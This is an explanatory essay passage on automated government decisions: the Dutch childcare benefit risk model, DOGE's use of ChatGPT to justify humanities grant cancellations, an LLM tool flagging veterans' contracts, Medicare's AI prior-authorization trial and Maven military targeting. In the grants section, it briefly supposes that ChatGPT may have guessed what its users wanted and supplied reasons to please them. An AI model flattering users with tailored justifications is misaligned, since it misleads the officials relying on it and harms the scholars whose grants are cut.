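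Parents who could not pay could normally ask for a personal payment plan, which based their instalments on their means for two years. The tax authority refused if it thought the debt probably came from malice or gross negligence. Parents labelled this way had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for a debt of €125,000 would be about €5,200 a month. If they missed payments, the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes, and some lost access to debt counselling. Between 2012 and 2019 it gave the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons or tell the parent what they were, so it does not show that 94% were innocent.

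The law did not clearly require this severity. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero when parents had not paid their contribution. He recommended a lower benefit and an individual assessment, but called the strict reading of the law "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudulent parents. It sought confirmation from the courts instead of putting the choice to ministers, and the courts upheld the strict reading until October 2019.

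Officials could not make exceptions for hard cases either. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause. The cabinet refused, in effect arguing that a department with so many payments to make should handle them mechanically.

### What the risk model did

Until 2011 the department's computer systems were so poor that it sometimes checked claims five years after paying them. A new system let it check far more claims before payment, and in 2013 the tax authority adopted the risk model to choose which ones to check.

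The model's developers compared past applications that had turned out to be correct with others that had not, and the model used several dozen indicators. Each indicator an application met added one or more points to its risk score, depending on the indicator's weight. The model was self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer changing it. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who was not told the reasons for the score.

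One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", so two parents with otherwise identical applications could get different scores because one of them was Polish. Income was another indicator. *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (NL Times, 2021) reports that the tax authority acknowledged low incomes had raised the score since at least March 2016. The algorithm had selected its indicators itself. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest-scoring cases had a household income under €20,000. Interpreting that figure properly would require knowing the share of all applicants with such incomes, but that share is very unlikely to have been close to 80%, since well-paid parents also receive the benefit.

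The model predicted which applications were incorrect, so the tax authority described its work as supervision, not fraud detection. Amnesty International disagrees, because the authority's 2016 policy documents treat supervision as a way to catch both errors and fraud early. The ambiguity matters because the department responded to paperwork errors by demanding repayment of a full year's benefit, and sometimes by accusing parents of fraud.

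According to Amnesty International, the department suspended a parent's payments as soon as the model selected that parent. An official then asked for further evidence. Parents who tried to find out what was wrong or missing often got no answer. So the department had delegated the decision to suspend payments to the model, while a person still decided whether to reclaim the money or call the parent a fraudster.

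Amnesty International concludes that the model amounted to racial profiling. It accepts that a state may check nationality to establish whether someone is eligible for a benefit, but argues that scoring people on citizenship to predict wrongdoing casts suspicion on each of them for what others in the group have done. The Dutch government replied that the model had not used nationality as a risk factor, since it only considered whether the applicant was Dutch. This defence is weak, because dividing people into Dutch and non-Dutch is dividing them by nationality. The data protection authority had already called the indicator discriminatory in 2020.

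Even if foreign citizens made more mistakes on the forms, perhaps because of the language, that would be a reason to help them rather than stop their payments. Amnesty International also found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it started using the model.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This finding covers the tax authority's supervision as a whole, not just the model, and officials were themselves selecting people by origin.

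### Harm that needed no algorithm

A parent's ruin usually took several decisions, and the model was involved in only some of them.

| Decision | What settled it |
|---|---|
| Whom to check | The risk model, tips about childcare agencies, or officials' searches by nationality |
| Whether to stop payments | Selection by the model, or an order covering all of an agency's clients |
| How much to reclaim | The all-or-nothing rule |
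| Whether to allow a payment plan | Officials' view of malice or gross negligence |

After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, civil servants investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. At most 2.5% of them had been under suspicion. Officials also called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

Statewatch's *Netherlands* (2021), which reproduces a BBC report, adds that the tax office admitted to giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The yes/no indicator for Dutch citizenship cannot explain those cases by itself, since a person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality is a Dutch citizen.

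In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to go after "facilitators", people who organised large-scale fraud. The team investigated childcare agencies and passed its recommendations to the benefits department, which could then stop payments to all of an agency's clients. The best-known case, CAF 11, began with two tips that a municipal health service sent in 2011 about a childminding agency called Dadim. CAF made 16 visits to childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. CAF did not inspect the agency until late May, after which it agreed with fiscal investigators and prosecutors that there was no evidence of fraud there. The department continued to treat the parents as suspects.

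Senior officials knew that this method would hurt innocent people. In February 2014 a manager told colleagues that 80% of the clients in such cases were "bad" and 20% "good". He later testified that he had meant this as a warning, and that the percentages were assumptions not based on any particular evidence. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach on the condition that people could get mistakes corrected. In practice they almost never could, because the department explained its decisions badly and took far too long to handle objections.

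At the same meeting, managers lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt, and added CAF's files to the sources for selecting risky cases. If the model was trained on those files as examples of incorrect claims, it would have learned partly from officials' suspicions.

The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, had a similar project to drive poor childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefits of parents whose paperwork contained errors. Its planners knew in advance that about 80% of the agencies had no timesheets, so they could expect to find errors almost everywhere.

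Other public bodies made the damage worse. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the House of Representatives' 2024 report from the second inquiry, found that agencies had shared unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores. Organisations that received them could treat a parent as a fraudster without looking at the case themselves.

For these reasons, Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) probably overstates the software's role by attributing the wrongful treatment of an estimated 26,000 people to a policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm". Official victim counts cannot show how many parents the model picked out. The finance ministry later used five criteria to decide whether officials had been biased against a parent, including stopping payments without an individual assessment and asking for too many documents. All five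 concern how officials handled a case rather than how it came to their attention.

### Fraud as a political cause

Benefit fraud had been a prominent issue in Dutch politics since the 1980s. A law that took effect in 1996 imposed heavier penalties on claimants, although Labour senators had warned that it would cause obvious injustices in many cases.

The worry about childcare benefit had some basis. Politicians had wanted parents to get their money quickly, so the department paid first and checked later, which made fraud easier. Some childminding agencies told parents they could have free childcare, which the rules did not allow. When Frans Weekers became state secretary (junior minister) for finance in 2010, his handover file warned that the system encouraged abuse and that spending exceeded the budget. That year's coalition agreement cut the tax authority's budget while promising to recover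 wrongly awarded benefits "regardless of the level of fraud".

MPs sometimes tried to protect parents. In November 2010 the House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to reclaim money from fraudulent agencies, not from parents who had acted in good faith. Ministers answered that parents were responsible for their own applications and could sue the agency, but De Appelbloesem, whose clients had prompted the motion, had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

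A new fraud law followed in January 2013, with higher fines and a minimum fine even for minor offences. Lodewijk Asscher, the Minister of Social Affairs, testified that there were soon signs that people who had made mistakes were being punished as fraudsters, and the law was softened. Several witnesses said the law had little effect on childcare benefit, where the all-or-nothing rule already did far more damage than a fine.

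In spring 2013 the media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The case had nothing to do with childcare, but it changed how the department treated everyone. Weekers visited the staff and told them that for him "enough was enough". According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, the 2024 inquiry found that newspapers had copied one another and created hype, when the reality was much more nuanced.

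The cabinet also formed a ministerial anti-fraud committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. Its letter to parliament that autumn said the authorities should distinguish errors from fraud and act proportionately. But the committee never discussed the CAF cases, and the department carried on as before. Rutte later conceded that the committee's emphasis on fraud might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

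The department also had a financial reason to be strict. Under a "business case" agreed in 2013, it received €25 million a year for extra checks, €16.5 million of it from the Ministry of Social Affairs' childcare budget, and had to recoup the sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department at the time, told the 2020 inquiry that the savings came from ordinary work, such as turning down applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. That may be true of much of the money, but in late 2018 the department moved staff from handling objections, where mistakes could be corrected, to carrying out checks to complete the business case. As a result, the new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

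### What the two inquiries blamed

A parliamentary inquiry committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in 2020 and reported on 17 December. It called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice and found that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

Some ministers had wanted to be more lenient with parents, so a hard line from ministers cannot fully explain what the committee found. In October 2012 officials offered Weekers three ways of dealing with De Appelbloesem's clients. He preferred to recover only the unpaid personal contributions, a more lenient approach than they advised, and approved a plan to do so on 17 December. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery in a similar case. Officials then told him that full recovery was the only legal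 option, and he gave way. His successor, Eric Wiebes, also supported reclaiming only the unpaid contributions, but dropped the idea after officials at Social Affairs opposed changing the law.

The committee attributed this inertia partly to the division of work. The finance ministry ran the benefit and Social Affairs set its conditions, so each could regard the problem as the other's. Ministers also heard about parents one case at a time, and believed the cases were fraud because officials presented them that way. Bad news often failed to reach the top. In March 2017 the department's technical coordinator, a senior specialist, wrote a memo acknowledging errors in CAF 11 and recommending compensation. The management team rejected the advice, and nobody told Wiebes. That September he told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called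 idiotic. Wiebes and Weekers both described a "layer of loam" in the tax authority that blocked information. This description suits both of them because it shifts blame to officials, but the handling of the memo shows that it was at least partly accurate.

The committee had to work quickly, and its terms of reference excluded the risk profiles, the blacklists and the role of the House of Representatives. The 2024 committee covered these subjects. It held 40 hearings in the autumn of 2023 to find out how the scandal could have happened. Its main conclusion was that "in a hardened political and social climate" all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

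The committee faulted the cabinet and parliament for passing poor laws and leaving known defects in place, some for almost two decades. Those laws made citizens responsible for getting complicated paperwork right and punished mistakes as fraud. Budget cuts and business cases in the executive rewarded agencies for finding fraud "even where none existed". Administrative courts knew how devastating the policies were and still failed to protect people. The committee, itself made up of MPs, also held MPs and journalists responsible for driving the demand for tougher measures.

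"Blindness" describes what happened more than it explains it, and it fits some of those involved poorly. Senior tax officials had known since at least 2014 that their methods would catch innocent parents. The committee's more specific findings about laws without exceptions, financial incentives and courts that deferred to the administration explain more, because they show why people who saw the harm could not or did not stop it. The committee warned that these patterns persist and that another scandal "could happen again tomorrow".

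### Counting the harm

When the government decided in 2020 to compensate victims, it expected several thousand. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The average award was about €40,400. Because the minimum payment was €30,000, that average does not show how much parents had owed.

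Recognised victims range from families who lost their homes to parents who repaid fairly little. In a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said parents who had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years would have to supply further evidence to claim compensation for additional damage.

The total is also in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The state had accepted many parents as victims because it assumed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without writing to them first. Seven sources told NRC that records of such letters existed, and government auditors had confirmed that the records were accurate.

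Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for compensation, rejected the claim in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded, and that a parent might qualify on several grounds. Her argument gives good reason to doubt the figure of 20,000 but does not establish a lower one. Only reassessing every case could do that, and she has ruled it out to spare parents further uncertainty. The 43,753 figure is therefore best read as the number of parents whose accounts the state accepted.

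The total the tax authority wrongly demanded is harder to establish. An internal memo from 2019 put the outstanding debts of people labelled malicious or grossly negligent at €192 million for the years 2005 to 2012. That figure excludes money they had already repaid, debts from later years, and the debts of people without the label.

The authorities also took children from some of the affected families into care. Dutch News' *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) reports the national statistics agency's count for 2015 to 2020, and by the time of the 2024 inquiry the reported number had passed 1,600. These figures do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt. They also exclude earlier years, because the Netherlands only began to register such data in 2015, ten years after it introduced the benefit.

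## How were language models used to cancel US grants and contracts?

The Dutch risk model chose which parents to check, but officials still decided how much money to demand from them. In the spring of 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) went further and had ChatGPT write the reasons for cancelling humanities grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, New York federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets, sworn testimony and facts the government admitted. Her tone is scathing and some of her remarks about ChatGPT are guesses, but the sequence of events was largely undisputed.

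### The grants before ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency founded in 1965, pays for books, archives, museum exhibits and historical research. A panel of specialists assesses each application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The agency almost never cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, where the recipient had broken the terms.

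On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. DEI is a loose label for policies meant to include people whom institutions have historically shut out. A second order that day told agencies to stop funding "gender ideology". On 26 February, a third order told every agency head to start reviewing all grants and contracts immediately, together with DOGE, and to finish within 30 days. DOGE, which Trump had created by executive order in January, had only an advisory role under these orders, and the agency heads were supposed to decide.

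The endowment's staff first reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one low, medium, high or "not applicable" according to how closely it related to the subjects in the president's orders. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination, but the agency did not cancel any based on the ratings alone.

On 12 March, two members of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team", Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted these labels were subjective. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs,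 points out that he did not search for "white" or "heterosexual".

Some of Fox's search terms picked out projects that the endowment's governing law specifically encouraged. In that law, Congress had told the endowment to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others. McMahon saw no sign that either man had read the law.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

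Fox then went back over grants that the staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the specialists' reviews or the projects' websites.

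The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and leaving DEI undefined lowered it further. Most humanities projects concern some people's history or culture, so a model could usually find a connection. For example, the Historic Albany Foundation wanted to restore the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York. ChatGPT answered that the project related to DEI because it celebrated the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. Another project, "How the City Became Plastic", traced how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the description and added "#DEI" without giving a reason.

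ChatGPT's other answers followed a pattern. The answer was yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon concluded that the difference was race.

Fox could have tested the prompt in an afternoon by reading 50 of the grants that ChatGPT had labelled as DEI and staff had marked "not applicable". In each case, either the model or the staff had misjudged the grant, or their definitions of DEI differed, so the sample would have given him a rough error rate. But he had set up the exercise to find grants that the staff had passed over, so each disagreement looked like a success. The wording of the question is enough to explain most of the answers McMahon quotes, though it is possible, as she suspected, that ChatGPT had worked out what its users wanted and supplied reasons to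 please them.

DOGE's final lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden remained, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because it linked them to DEI. The other 420 or so were apparently cancelled for other reasons. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to remove grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, and McDonald understood the aim as a "clean slate".

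It is hard to tell from these numbers how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT. According to Cavanaugh, a grant that ChatGPT labeled as DEI could not go on the list to keep. But reviewers who cancelled 97% of grants would probably have cancelled many of the same ones without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's main contribution may have been to write a reason for each cancellation faster than staff could.

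### The chairman who could not refuse

Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list he received. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and that some of the reasons made no sense.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. The next day McDonald emailed Fox, asking him to spare the grants whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They had also added grants of their own to the list, including one for Holocaust education at a Catholic university, which McDonald regarded as neither DEI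 nor waste.

Fox sent the notices from an email address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. On 3 April he reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out. The notices said "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process, and gave an address for urgent questions only. A scholar whose project ChatGPT had misread was not told that it had been involved, and could not appeal to anyone able to change the result.

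McDonald checked at least part of the list and found mistakes, but he no longer had the power to act on them. DOGE had taken over the decision Congress had given him, and then relied on ChatGPT's answers to justify what it decided. McDonald still testified that he had made the final decisions. McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why some grants survived when similar ones did not.

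The government argued that an elected administration may set its own priorities and reduce waste. McMahon accepted this for future grants, within the limits set by Congress, but held that it did not allow DOGE to withdraw existing grants because of the views they seemed to express. The government also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to inform the reasons for the cancellations, so any discrimination came from the software. She replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that she also permanently barred the government from enforcing them.

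### A tool for cancelling veterans' contracts

The same 30-day order applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics and buys many of its services from private companies. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code that DOGE used there and interviewed the engineer who wrote it, Sahil Lavingia. He had almost 15 years' experience in software, but none in health care or government. He started work on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version of the code the next day with help from AI.

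Lavingia told ProPublica that the department had 90,000 contracts and that nobody could review them by hand in 30 days. The department puts the number at 76,000. He was still right about the deadline, because even that many would have meant reading more than 2,500 contracts a day.

The tool ran a language model in two passes, each limited to the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it.

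In its first pass, the model output a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool did not need to extract these values, because the correct figures were available in public databases.

In the second pass, the model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag "soft services", DEI and work that the department's own staff could do. They did not define a "necessary" consultant or DEI. ProPublica showed in a separate analysis of the prompts that the model flagged internet service for the department's offices because it was several steps removed from patient care.

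The tool also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The first pass had returned "not found" for every field. The model then classified the contract as meeting the criteria for cancellation, on the grounds that there was no evidence of a link to patient care. Missing information therefore counted against a contract, which is dangerous when the tool reads only the first few pages.

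The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that the department could easily bring the work in-house. The department had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials were aiming to cut about 80,000 jobs.

ProPublica found that the prompt contained corrections from earlier runs, all for cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one passage probably came from a colleague's complaint that the script was "not being aggressive enough". Developers who correct only the misses are likely to produce more false positives, and they will not find out how many.

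The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, the department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of those to the list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Even if all 600 had come from the list, the department would have cancelled fewer than a third of the flagged contracts. The true share was probably lower, because DOGE was already picking out contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. Reviewers had not necessarily rejected the rest, since some may still have been awaiting a decision.

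The department said that the tool did not decide anything. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times, and he called the process a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia said that he only handed over a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output. This is a better defence than the government had in the humanities case, because the department's own employees handled the list before any contracts were cancelled. It is hard to verify, though, since employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

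### Grants for children and families

The Department of Health and Human Services also used AI to enforce the orders on DEI and gender. FedScoop found two tools for this, both supplied by the data company Palantir, in the department's published inventory of its AI systems. They check grants and job descriptions at the Administration for Children and Families, which funds child welfare and family services. The agency said it uses them to make review more efficient and reduce work for staff.

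The screening covers new applications as well as existing grants, according to The Story Exchange's summary of a report by the magazine WIRED. Briefly's *HHS Is Using AI Tools From Palantir to Target 'DEI'*, another digest of the WIRED report, quotes the inventory's description of the AI's output as "initial flags and priorities for discussion", which go to the programme office for final review. The agency's specialists therefore make the final decision, at least formally, whereas DOGE had overruled the equivalent officials at the humanities endowment. But the review requirement does not show how often the office disagrees with a flag. Rejected applicants may also find it harder to complain than people whose grants were cancelled, because they have no award to point to and may never learn that the AI flagged them.

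### Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatment

In 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a trial called WISeR in which private companies use AI to help review requests for treatment. Traditional Medicare rarely requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient, but the trial requires it for more than a dozen procedures in six states (Hanson 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). A licensed clinician must sign off before a company's refusal becomes formal (PYMNTS, *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*).

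The agency that runs Medicare gave more warning than DOGE did. It announced the trial in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, on 1 July 2025, six months before it began. The agency argued in the notice that requiring approval for a few services had helped reduce spending significantly without changing the rules on what was medically necessary. The companies began accepting requests on 5 January 2026 for treatment from 15 January, to leave time for processing, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that the agency also delayed two of the planned services.

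The weakness is that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, so they gain when they refuse. Medicare tried to limit this incentive. The National Law Review explains that a company is not paid for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, and that it must return the money if the doctor later wins an appeal. However, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim, so the doctor must do the work without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If the doctor or patient gives up, the company can keep its payment even if the refusal was wrong.

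The early results are poor, though it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after review, so most of the requests that failed at first, about 22 of every 38, were later approved. Some of those first submissions may have lacked documents, so this share is not an error rate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients, in the first 1,000 or so pages. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous". EFF campaigns for tighter limits on automated decisions, and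 it argued for them again when it published a second batch of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). But that batch includes letters from Medicare itself. Hanson reports that between January and March the agency confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

Some of these problems could have occurred without AI, since any new approval process creates paperwork and needs staff. EFF says that little is known about the companies' systems, and it is unclear whether they use language models. The trial's legal position is also uncertain, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains.

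### Ends and means

The administration's ideology set the goals. The president issued orders against DEI weeks before anyone at DOGE wrote a prompt, so there is evidence of that goal apart from the tools. Cavanaugh said his team's purpose was to reduce spending by "useless small agencies". Removing DEI mattered less at Veterans Affairs, where the model flagged very few contracts for that reason. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who reviewed the prompts for ProPublica, saw in them an assumption that contracts are almost inherently wasteful.

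Institutional culture shaped how officials pursued these goals. At the humanities endowment, staff and DOGE reviewed many of the same grants under the same orders, but the staff used graded ratings while Fox used a yes-or-no question with an undefined term. McDonald's dispute with DOGE was about grants unrelated to DEI, and he did not oppose cancelling DEI grants. Better methods would probably have spared the grant for the Dutch house in Albany, but they would not have made the policy lawful, because McMahon objected to cancelling grants for their viewpoint, however accurately officials identified it.

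The two explanations overlap, however. The president himself set the 30-day deadline, and Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly partly to stop government employees "dragging their feet". Its speed therefore reflected distrust of those employees as much as a working habit, and that distrust helps to explain why DOGE put outsiders in charge and ignored the people who knew the grants.

Medicare operated under the same president, but it published its plans, required a clinician to sign refusals and challenged its contractors within weeks. The administration's beliefs therefore did not require DOGE's methods. The comparison is limited because Medicare had run approval schemes before, and its officials wanted to reduce the programme's spending, not end it. Fox and Cavanaugh were reviewing an agency of the kind their team considered useless, so they had little reason to consult its experts.

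## Did the same pressures shape AI-assisted targeting in the US military?

The US military plans many of its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, whose tools also screen grants at the health department. Maven shows drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. It marks objects that may be enemy vehicles or people, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. Albergotti reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that planners now do in minutes what used to take hours or days. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system.

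Commanders still decide what to strike. US doctrine requires them to distinguish military objects from civilian ones, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Their formal role resembles that of officials in the Dutch student grants department of the early 1980s, who could accept or reject whatever the computer proposed. Whether a commander has judged a target or merely approved it depends on how well staff checked it first.

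When Maven looks for vehicles in drone video, it may mistake one object for another, and testers can measure how often by comparing its labels with what was there. When it suggests a building from a military database, it repeats any mistake in the record, and a test of its image recognition would not find that mistake.

### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use software to find objects in surveillance footage. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!, and Palantir took over. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says Maven has been used in Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according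 to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus.

The military began using Maven when its image recognition was still poor. The first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites later Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60% overall and human analysts' at 84%. As with fraud flags, low accuracy is tolerable only if analysts check each mark before anyone acts on it. The figures are old, so they are a poor guide to the version used over Iran.

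Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle carried three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was treating its passengers as enemies.

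### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* is also the first attempt to see whether civilian deaths changed when Maven arrived. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from military operations, published it with The Intercept in November 2026. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Maven's AI reached a base there, with those in the two years after. The figures in the first, second and last rows below come from a blog's summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row follows from them.

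| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for about 19. Maven is meant to find more targets faster, which is consistent with the increase in strikes.

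But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rule that commanders there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. A before-and-after count in one country cannot separate their effects from Maven's, and with so few deaths, one or two disastrous strikes could shift the ratio.

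The Intercept ran the study under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate, but it suggests that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot show. The study is better evidence against Palantir's claim to the researchers that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, because strikes in Somalia became deadlier for civilians after Maven arrived.

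The Pentagon could settle much of this by disclosing which strikes used AI, but it may not know. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and the newspaper The Independent asked about the strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the military cannot work out how often AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people.

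### Testing among the "blockers"

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In the memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what their users intend.

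Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a paragraph on eliminating "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. He may have meant to remove obstacles to testing, but he ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he counted testing as an obstacle. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and told the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

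He ordered that success be measured by deployment speed, use and effect on the mission. The unclassified memo includes no measure of how often a system marks a civilian object as military. Managers who report monthly on speed but never on these false positives have a reason to neglect such errors, much as the Australian officials who had promised savings had a reason not to ask how many debts were real.

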